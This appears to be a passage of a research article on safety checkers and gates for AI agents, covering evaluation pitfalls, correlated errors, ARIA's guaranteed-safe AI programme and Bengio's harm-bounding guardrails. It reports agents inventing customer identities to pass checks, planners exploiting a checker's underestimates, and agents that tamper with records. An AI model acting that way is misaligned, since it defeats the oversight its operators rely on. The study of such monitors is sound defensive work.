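The reviewer intercepted up to 94 per cent of proposals that broke a rule, but safe success exceeded 5 per cent in only one of the twelve combinations of model, tasks and design. The reviewed runs used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

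Most of the violations were invented identifiers. In one run, a customer hesitated to identify himself, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the run counted as a success. Such violations occurred in 93.7 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In the same setting, the reviewer intercepted 94 per cent of bad proposals, but it presumably let these lookups through because it had been instructed to approve every search for a customer.

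The "verifier tax" was the extra tokens used for checking. The table doesn't show that checking reduced safe success, despite what the term suggests. Safe success was close to zero without a reviewer, and for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks it rose from one run in 150 to seven with a reviewer.

Another flaw in the design was that if the reviewer rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the third one anyway. The same bad action could count as three interceptions and still take effect. But this happened in only 28 runs, and when Sah and colleagues recalculated the results with those runs counted as failures, the number of successes fell by only one.

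### Whether stronger agents do better

Sah and colleagues leave open whether larger models would show the same gap. Their two models succeeded in only 21.3 per cent of runs without any errors or rejections, and in 18.7 per cent of runs where the reviewer rejected something but no other error occurred. The low success rate after a rejection therefore seems to be due more to weak agents than to the rejection itself.

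Later studies found that a gate can raise safe success considerably. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn a company's written policy into fixed rules, which a small program then applied to each call. On airline tasks from a newer version of the same benchmark, safe success rose from 32.4 to 47.6 per cent with a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 18.4 to 46.8 per cent with Llama 3.3 70B. On retail tasks, it rose from 41.0 to 47.8 per cent, but that gain almost disappears if one "yes" from a customer may cover several changes. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), a gate raised safe and useful completion across four models from 22.0 to 58.9 per cent according to one judge, and from 22.1 to 54.4 per cent according to another.

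The Gemma model is not much larger than GPT-OSS-20B, so size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The kind of checker may matter more, since Yu and colleagues used fixed rules while Sah and colleagues had a small model review its own work. The two studies also count violations differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

A checker has less unsafe success to remove when the agents are the strongest ones. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), eleven frontier models reached the goal in 89.2 per cent of runs on office tasks, 77.8 per cent safely and 11.4 per cent with collateral damage. Most of the damage came from ambiguous requests. When requests were clear, only 4.1 per cent of successful runs caused any. With agents like these, the harmless work that a checker blocks matters more. In *Sapien* (2026), four recent models completed 43 of 80 office tasks with a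 policy gate and 45 without it.

### When dangerous actions are rare

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a checker has a miss rate of 17 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, the rates Anthropic measured for auto mode. Of 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 83 | 17 |
| Harmless | About 400 | About 99,500 |

Although the false-alarm rate is tiny, five in six blocks are mistakes, because harmless actions are so much more common than dangerous ones. Reviewing every blocked action for two minutes would take a person 16 hours. If one action in 20 were dangerous, 92 per cent of the same checker's blocks would be correct. Anyone who reports how often a checker's blocks are correct should also report how common dangerous actions were in the test.

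### Retrying until a plan passes

Generate-and-test systems make a low miss rate look better than it is. Suppose 90 per cent of an agent's plans are bad, the checker passes 5 per cent of the bad ones, and it passes every good one. Of 1,000 proposals, 45 bad plans and 100 good ones pass, so 45 of 145 accepted plans, or 31 per cent, are bad. In general, with b for the share of bad proposals and m for the miss rate, the share of accepted plans that are bad is

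bm / (bm + 1 − b).

If only half the proposals were bad, the same checker would accept a bad plan 5 per cent of the time. The safety of the accepted plans therefore depends on how often the agent proposes bad ones, as well as on the checker's miss rate.

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so further retries don't make an accepted plan more reliable. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this limits accuracy no matter how much computing power is used. In their programming tests, accepted programs from weaker models were also wrong more often than those from stronger models. When they penalized accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten. If an agent produces only bad plans for a task, any plan that passes is bad, so giving up early is safer.

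The formula assumes that the agent's proposals don't depend on the checker's weaknesses. A planner that searches for the lowest predicted risk breaks this assumption. Suppose 20 plans each have a true risk of 10 per cent, and the checker's estimates scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest of the 20 will typically be about 4.4 per cent. The planner chooses that plan, and it passes a limit of 5 per cent. If the planner searched 1,000 plans, the lowest estimate would typically be even further off. Testers should therefore measure errors on the plans that an agent selects with the checker in place, as well as on a random sample.

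### Errors that the agent and the checker share

A second opinion is worth less if both parties tend to make the same mistakes. If a dangerous action takes effect only when the agent misjudges it and the checker misses it, then

P(both fail) = P(agent misjudges) × P(checker misses | agent misjudges).

The last factor is the checker's miss rate on the cases that fooled the agent, which can be much higher than its miss rate overall. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the same probability through the two overall error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between the errors:

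P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the agent misjudges 10 per cent of dangerous actions and the checker misses 5 per cent, the result depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Both fail | Checker's miss rate when the agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | 50% |

Language models' errors correlate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even if they came from different companies.

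Adding more reviewers helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation r of 0.39. By a standard formula, k judges with that correlation are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

independent votes, which gives 2.2 for nine judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings.

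Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit in the common advice to choose a checker from another company. They tested 15 open models on simple true-or-false claims and read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, that share rose slightly. The models' individual error rates mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

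Neither study tested agents' actions. When an agent acts, it and its checker may also rely on the same information. If both look up backups in an inventory last updated in March, both will count on a backup that may no longer exist, even if they are very different models. Wang and colleagues warn of such "common-mode failure" in systems where one model both proposes actions and evaluates them. A short program that reads the backup server directly may be a better check than a large model that reads the inventory.

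Some shared errors are detectable without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked both models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as "the backup is complete" and "the backup is incomplete". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The test misses cases where both models accept the wrong claim and reject the right one, which were common in their experiments.

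### What small samples support

The range of 9 to 30 per cent for auto mode's miss rate, based on about nine misses in 52 cases, comes from the Wilson formula. For an observed rate p in n cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The 17 expected misses in 100,000 actions could therefore be anywhere from 9 to 30. Narrowing the interval to about 5 percentage points either side would take about 220 cases, and narrowing it to 2 points would take about 1,360.

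Repeated runs of the same task add less information than new tasks, because a task that is hard in one run is usually hard in the next. Yu and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks five times each and calculated their intervals by task. The gate raised ordinary task success by 8.4 points, but the interval ran from −1.2 to 18.0, so the true effect could be zero. It raised safe success by 15.2 points, with an interval from 7.2 to 24.0.

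The 3/n rule for testing world models applies to checkers too. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n dangerous cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent at

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 52 cases without a miss, the miss rate could still be as high as 5.6 per cent, and after 300 it could still be as high as 1 per cent. Only dangerous cases count towards these totals. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, it would take about 300,000 actions in ordinary use to produce 300 dangerous cases, and someone would have to find them.

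### When a gate guarantees its own score

As with Soteria, if the researchers count violations with the gate's own rules, the gate's design partly guarantees that they will find none. A count of zero shows that the gate works as designed and that no call bypassed it, but not that the rules cover everything the company's policy requires.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote customer-service policies as rules in Lean and proved that their gate applies the rules correctly. Agents without the gate made at least 33 forbidden calls, and agents with it made none. But a language model that judged the runs against the original written policy found a violation in 6.5 per cent of runs with the gate, compared with 9.7 per cent of runs without it. Some of these were the judge's mistakes. Others involved requirements that nobody had turned into rules, or incorrect records of a customer's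 consent.

Yu and colleagues avoided the circularity by writing a separate set of rules only for measuring. By this measure, the gate reduced violations from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent of the changes that agents made in the airline tasks. In retail, the rate with the gate was 3.3 per cent at first, but an audit of a sample of calls showed that the measuring rules wrongly accepted some refunds and exchanges. The gate didn't enforce the missing requirements either, so adding two measuring rules to cover them raised the rate to 6.9 per cent without any change in the agents' behaviour.

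A rate per action is also not enough, because a gate could achieve a low rate just by preventing most of the work. In the airline figures, guarded agents made 116 changes, compared with 353 by unguarded agents, and only the rise in safe success rules out that explanation.

### A way to test a checker

A tester can start with real cases, which at least two people should label before the checker judges them. Agreement can be hard to reach. Yu and colleagues had a language model re-judge 159 calls, and its verdicts matched those from their measuring rules 52 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Of the 77 disagreements, 43 came from different readings of the policy and 30 from the model's factual errors. The company should therefore settle what its policy means before anyone counts errors.

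Because real disasters are rare, the tester also has to plant faults. A good way to do this is to take a recorded run and change a single fact. For example, the checker should allow an agent to delete a directory that has a backup, but block the same command when the tester removes the backup from the record. A checker that reacts only to the word "delete" will get one of the two cases wrong. Planted faults include only what the tester thought of, so the tester should report their results separately from those for real cases.

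The test tasks must also differ from those used to write the rules or tune the thresholds, ideally in subject as well as wording. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) compares guard models in familiar and unfamiliar domains. With three guards that had no special training on the policies, agents still made a forbidden call in 10 to 17 per cent of the episodes designed to provoke one, across both kinds of domain. With a specially trained guard, the rate was about 8 per cent in each, so the training carried over to unfamiliar domains.

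Before the checker is allowed to block anything, the tester can run it silently alongside the agent and record what it would have blocked. Yu and colleagues did this with recorded runs from a telecoms company's customer service. One rule had passed every automatic check of its form, but would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that ended successfully. They could repair it before it stopped any real work. A silent trial can't show how the agent would respond to a block, so the tester also needs live runs in a copy of the system. When Sankar and colleagues ran such tests, agents later met the missing requirement and carried out 5.5 per cent of the denied actions, or 9.1 per cent when the denial included a reason. A higher figure isn't always better, because many of the denied actions that were never carried out should not have been.

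Finally, the tester should divide the total time spent by the number of safe successes. In the airline tasks of Yu and colleagues, an average run took 20.1 seconds without the gate and 21.3 with it. Since more runs succeeded safely with the gate, the time per safe success fell from 62 to 45 seconds. Using a language model as the reviewer lengthened the average run to 37.1 seconds but did not significantly change task success. The total should also include the time people spend on false alarms.

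*AgentBoundary* (2026) keeps three results separate instead of combining them into one score: how much useful work the agent does, how often it acts unsafely, and how often it refuses or stops even though a safe way forward exists. A hospital and a game studio can then weigh the same results differently.

### How good the published evidence is

Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a system from medical research, to rate the evidence for nine main claims in their review. Each claim started at "High" and lost a level for each of these weaknesses found in its evidence: limitations in the studies, conflicting results, narrow test settings and imprecise figures.

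| Claim | Rating |
|---|---|
| No agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | Moderate |
| Over 90% of models' temporal-logic formulas are grammatically valid | Moderate |
| 25 to 34% of models' PDDL translations have the right meaning | Very Low |
| Enforcing temporal rules gives full compliance in closed settings | Very Low |
| Static checks find structural defects in workflows in under a second | Very Low |
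| Probabilistic monitoring warns up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms | Very Low |
| Enforcement reduces safe success (the verifier tax) | Very Low |
| Self-criticism improves plans by about 20% | Very Low |
| Models complete 86% of proofs in a Dafny benchmark | Very Low |

A "Very Low" rating means that the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. The two better-supported claims are not about whether a checker works. The first is based on 16 agents from 2024, and the second is about grammar. The verifier tax was rated three levels lower because it is based on one study of one benchmark, with no confidence interval for its main figures.

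The ratings may even be generous. GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low", and Dantas and colleagues note that stricter readers should lower every rating by a level. The first search also missed ten eligible studies. One reviewer chose the original 38. Three authors, who agreed well with one another, found the other ten when they screened the results of a repeated search in September 2026.

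The review's main search ended in May 2026, before the studies in which gates raised safe success appeared. Those studies contradict the general claim that enforcement reduces safe success, which the original table did little to support. They don't refute Sah and colleagues' figures, because they used different models, checkers and definitions of a violation.

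## Whether guarantees can extend to the open world

Testing shows how a checker did on the cases tried. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this insufficient for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. They point out that testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. They want developers to provide quantitative guarantees instead, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. They give the example of civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

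### Levels of assurance

A guarantee in this sense can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computation. Its value depends on the world model, the specification and the checker, so Dalrymple and colleagues grade each by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
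| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against scientists' own models | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few properties | Randomised tests |
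| 4 | Provably sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated search for failures, from outside |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | The same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would eventually cover every input |
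| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where problems are likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with known coverage after a limited time |
| 9 | | | Sound limit on the chance of failure, including proofs |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees require a checker at level 8 or above. Soteria's proofs about airline plans reach level 9, but its specification, a few dozen rules for one company, is only at level 3. Claude Code's auto mode has a specification at level 2 and hardly any world model. A high level in one column can't make up for a low one in another, so a level 9 proof about a trained simulator establishes only what the simulator would predict.

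### A DNA synthesiser with a guarantee

The paper's eight examples range from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. One is a gate for machines that make DNA to order. The specification requires the gate to reject any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or toxin, and to accept sequences that benefit health. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. For each order, an AI system must verify that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit.

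Suppose a laboratory orders a gene for a new vaccine, and the risk limit is one in a million. The checker would need a world model that covers which proteins the sequence encodes, what they do in a human body and what else a customer could make with them. The example mentions such a model but gives no method for building it. Without the model, a cautious checker has to reject every unfamiliar sequence, including the vaccine gene.

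Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a much easier goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification is a list of forbidden sequences, and the checker compares each order with it. The world model only has to cover the machine, which must produce exactly the sequence that passed the check. This guarantee may be achievable, but it does not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

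### ARIA's change of course

David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, led an attempt to put the idea into practice at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the budget is £59 million. The original plan dates from early 2024. Ammann (2026) recounts in *Safeguarded AI* that the aim was to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

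The programme had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce AI that could use the tools, and applications. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* reported that nine teams would work on the applications. One of the programme's teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of those chains.

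In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple cancelled the next stage of the machine-learning part. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen no winners, because he expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million went to the tools. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, but let existing projects finish. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than a general chat service because it thought developers might not make high-risk models openly available, a hypothesis it says events have falsified. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, says timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely.

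By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight projects, with £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, such as code on Android devices. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. ARIA is still developing its own toolkit, and plans to include a database that accepts a new theorem only if a small, trusted program has checked its proof. ARIA's programme ends in late 2027.

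A gatekeeper has to show that an AI system's actions are acceptable, which requires a model of everything those actions might affect. A verified firewall, which Dalrymple suggested as a first demonstration, instead has to keep out attackers of any kind. Proving that it does requires a model of only the firewall and what an attacker can send. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that already has permission to be inside.

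### Keeping many theories at once

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of theories of the world that all fit the evidence, instead of trusting a single model. It assumes that one of the theories is right, but that nobody knows which. A majority vote among the theories fails if the right one is in the minority. The highest prediction of harm from any of them is a safe upper limit, because it can't be lower than the right theory's prediction.

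Real theories are not equally plausible, so the checker weights them:

1. Give each theory a starting weight, the prior.
2. After each observation, multiply a theory's weight by the probability it gave to that observation, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Sort the theories by weight. Keep a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the likelier ones.
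4. Block an action if any remaining theory puts the probability of harm above the limit.

Suppose an agent wants to delete the results directory in the disk-space case. The checker started with four theories about the backup server, each with a prior probability of 25 per cent, and has updated those probabilities using a year of records.

| Theory about the server | Weight now | Chance that deleting destroys data |
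|---|---|---|
| It keeps a separate copy of everything | 95% | 0% |
| It misses one directory in five | 4% | 20% |
| It synchronises, so deletions spread to it | 0.9% | 100% |
| It keeps no copies | 0.1% | 100% |

The weighted average risk is 1.8 per cent, which would be within a 5 per cent limit. With α = 0.005, the checker drops only the last theory. The synchronisation theory remains and predicts that loss is certain, so the checker blocks the deletion. The agent can change this by collecting evidence. If it deletes a test file and the server's copy is still there much later, the synchronisation theory loses nearly all its weight. If it then finds that the directory matches its backup, no plausible theory predicts a loss.

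### The bound and its price

Let i* be the true theory and P(i*) its prior. If α is less than δ × P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept.

The proof starts from the fact that, on average, the reciprocal of the true theory's weight never rises as evidence comes in. The chance that the weight ever falls below δ times its prior is therefore at most δ. As long as the weight stays above that level, it exceeds α, and because the weights sum to 1, the true theory passes the test in step 3. In the example, α = 0.005 and a prior of 25 per cent give a confidence of just under 98 per cent.

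The main assumption is that the true theory is on the list. None of the four theories includes the colleague's nightly program, so the checker above would never block a deletion because of it. A longer list is more likely to include the true theory, but it divides the prior probability among more theories. If the true theory's prior is one in a million, 95 per cent confidence requires α to be below one in 20 million. The checker must then also take into account theories that are almost certainly wrong.

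Bengio and colleagues measured the effect in a game with ten slot machines. Each machine's average payout depended on a hidden rule, drawn from 1,024 equally likely possibilities. A payout above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the game, so the most profitable machines were also the most dangerous. Over 10,000 games, a gate with a very small α refused almost everything, so agents rarely caused explosions but earned little. With α close to 1, the gate rarely refused and agents often caused explosions. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a gate that averaged over the theories, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more.

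One gate in the experiment was given the true rule, but many agents using it still died when the limit was a 10 per cent risk per action. A game had up to 25 actions, so the risk over a whole game could reach 93 per cent.

The method also addresses the forged status page described earlier. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another may predict when the records show harm. Both fit the evidence equally well until the records are first wrong. With a small enough α, the checker will very probably keep both theories until then. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the checker can block the first attempt.

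No one can calculate exact weights for theories of the whole world, so Bengio and colleagues expect neural networks to estimate them. The bound doesn't cover the networks' errors, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the networks underestimate. The paper lists how to correct for this as one of six open problems.

### Scientist AI

Bengio's later work is about how to train such an estimator. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build it, and he writes in *Introducing LawZero* that the system, when used as a guardrail, should assess whether a proposed action is likely to cause harm.

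*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design. The predictor's training data separate what people said from what is true. For example, a note reading "safe to delete" counts as evidence that somebody wrote it, but does not settle whether deletion is safe. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after people use it, so the predictor has no incentive to steer events.

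The guardrail takes the logarithm of the odds of harm, p/(1 − p), if the agent acts and subtracts the same figure for if it does not. If a deletion raises the chance of a loss from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the difference is about 4, and the guardrail blocks the deletion if its threshold is lower than that. Copying the files from the failing disk cuts the risk from 50 to 10 per cent. The difference is −2.2, so the guardrail allows the copying, which a fixed limit on risk would have blocked.

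LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a catastrophe, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns should be rare among all possible predictors, and nothing in the training favours them. This is a reasonable argument about hidden goals, but it offers little protection in the disk-space case, where one honest mistake is enough to destroy the results. The paper states that the argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agents that contain the predictor. The guarantee is also relative to what the training data support, not to the truth, and the paper gives requirements for separating claims from facts but no finished method.

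*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) questions the need for an untrusted agent if the guardrail supervising it has to be just as intelligent. Bengio partly accepts this point in his recent work. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in April 2026, he says that the predictor itself can become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be so solid in practice, and expect it to arrive too late because the leading models improve quickly and are expensive to match.

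### People, cells and missing measurements

Dickson gives the most detailed criticism of guaranteed safe AI in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds, who wrote a widely used program for testing software, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving DNA safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

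One commenter replied that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than his opponents make, because a synthesiser could check narrower questions. This is a good defence of the synthesiser with a list, but it does not support the more ambitious example, which requires a limit on the risk of any harmful use.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people with a whole set of allowed behaviours instead of a single prediction. Suppose a car's model allows a pedestrian to walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, and the pedestrian can walk 5 metres in that time. The car may therefore pass at that speed only if everyone is at least 5 metres from its path. At 5 m/s, 1.25 metres is enough. The guarantee doesn't require predicting what each pedestrian will do, but it would fail if someone ran, and a car that kept to it would have to drive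 very slowly on most city streets.

Even a perfect model needs data on the present state of the world. Dickson cites a project at Google that took years to map a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. His opponents concede in a footnote that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that physics alone can't supply. They propose to infer such facts from data and to treat the remaining uncertainty cautiously. The slot-machine experiment suggests the drawbacks of this approach when little is known.

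### Proofs about models

Dickson mainly objects that a proof applies to symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. It showed that certain internal faults would not make the program fail, but it did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent.

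Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They would also watch for signs during operation that the model is wrong, and switch to a backup system if it is. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality, and he would rather people spent the time examining particular threats. Both have a point. An explicit assumption is easier to test, as with a car's braking rate. But writing down an assumption about how a new protein behaves in the body does not help anyone find out whether it is true.

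A bolder reply in the same paper is that an AI system can endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But this doesn't show that a checker could have such a model. A dangerous system needs only one plan that works and can choose one whose effects are easy to predict, whereas a checker needs a model that covers every plan it might receive and that people can trust.

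In the discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, made two further replies. The first, which resembles Christiano's answer about programs that halt, is that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify. This also limits the force of a theorem in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026). Under that theorem, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs violate the policy. If none can, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. An organisation can avoid this by choosing a policy that a program can decide, though that policy may leave out part of what the organisation cares about.

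Omohundro's second reply is that AI will soon write the models and proofs. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not with models or measurements until it was too late to matter. Omohundro was right about proofs, and ARIA changed its programme partly for that reason. Whether AI can write the models depends on the subject. AI can turn a company's rules into logic because the rules are already written down. It can't deduce the state of a patient's cells from text, however good it is at mathematics, so someone still has to take the measurements.

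Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. The usual answer is inspections and hardware that reveals tampering. Ammann lists this among the programme's unsolved problems.

### Where the requirements hold now

A guarantee needs a precise definition of a violation, a way to read the present state, and a model that includes everything that could happen.

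| Setting | Definition of a violation | Present state | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company software behind a gate | Precise for most written rules | In the database | Complete if every change goes through known tools |
| Robot or machine in a closed-off area | Precise | Measurable, with known error | Reliable within tested limits |
| City traffic | Precise for collisions | Partly hidden | Reliable only with wide margins |
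| Unfamiliar DNA | Vague beyond a list | Mostly unknown | Missing |
| Markets and politics | Disputed | Mostly unknown | Missing, and people react to predictions |

Closed software meets the requirements best because its designers can change it to suit the checker. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives an example from an airline benchmark, where the original tool for cancelling a ticket took only the ticket number. The guarded version also requires the customer's identity and checks that it matches the ticket's owner, so an agent can't use the tool to cancel a stranger's ticket, even if someone persuades it to try.

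Fencing off an area helps in a similar way. It keeps out people, who are the hardest part to predict, and leaves quantities that engineers can measure, such as speed and braking distance. Stopping is also usually safe there, which gives the checker a simple fallback.

Software loses these advantages once it can reach the open internet. A commenter on Dickson's essay asks how anyone could prove that a program will never send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. Proving this would require the code of every system the program might contact. Omohundro proposes protecting the other systems instead, and ARIA has chosen the same approach.

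Even ARIA now has more modest aims for biology, economies and the climate. Ammann writes that work on scientific models may have to verify consistency instead of correctness. A checker could then show that a plan for an epidemic follows from the stated assumptions about infection and behaviour, but people would have to judge the assumptions.
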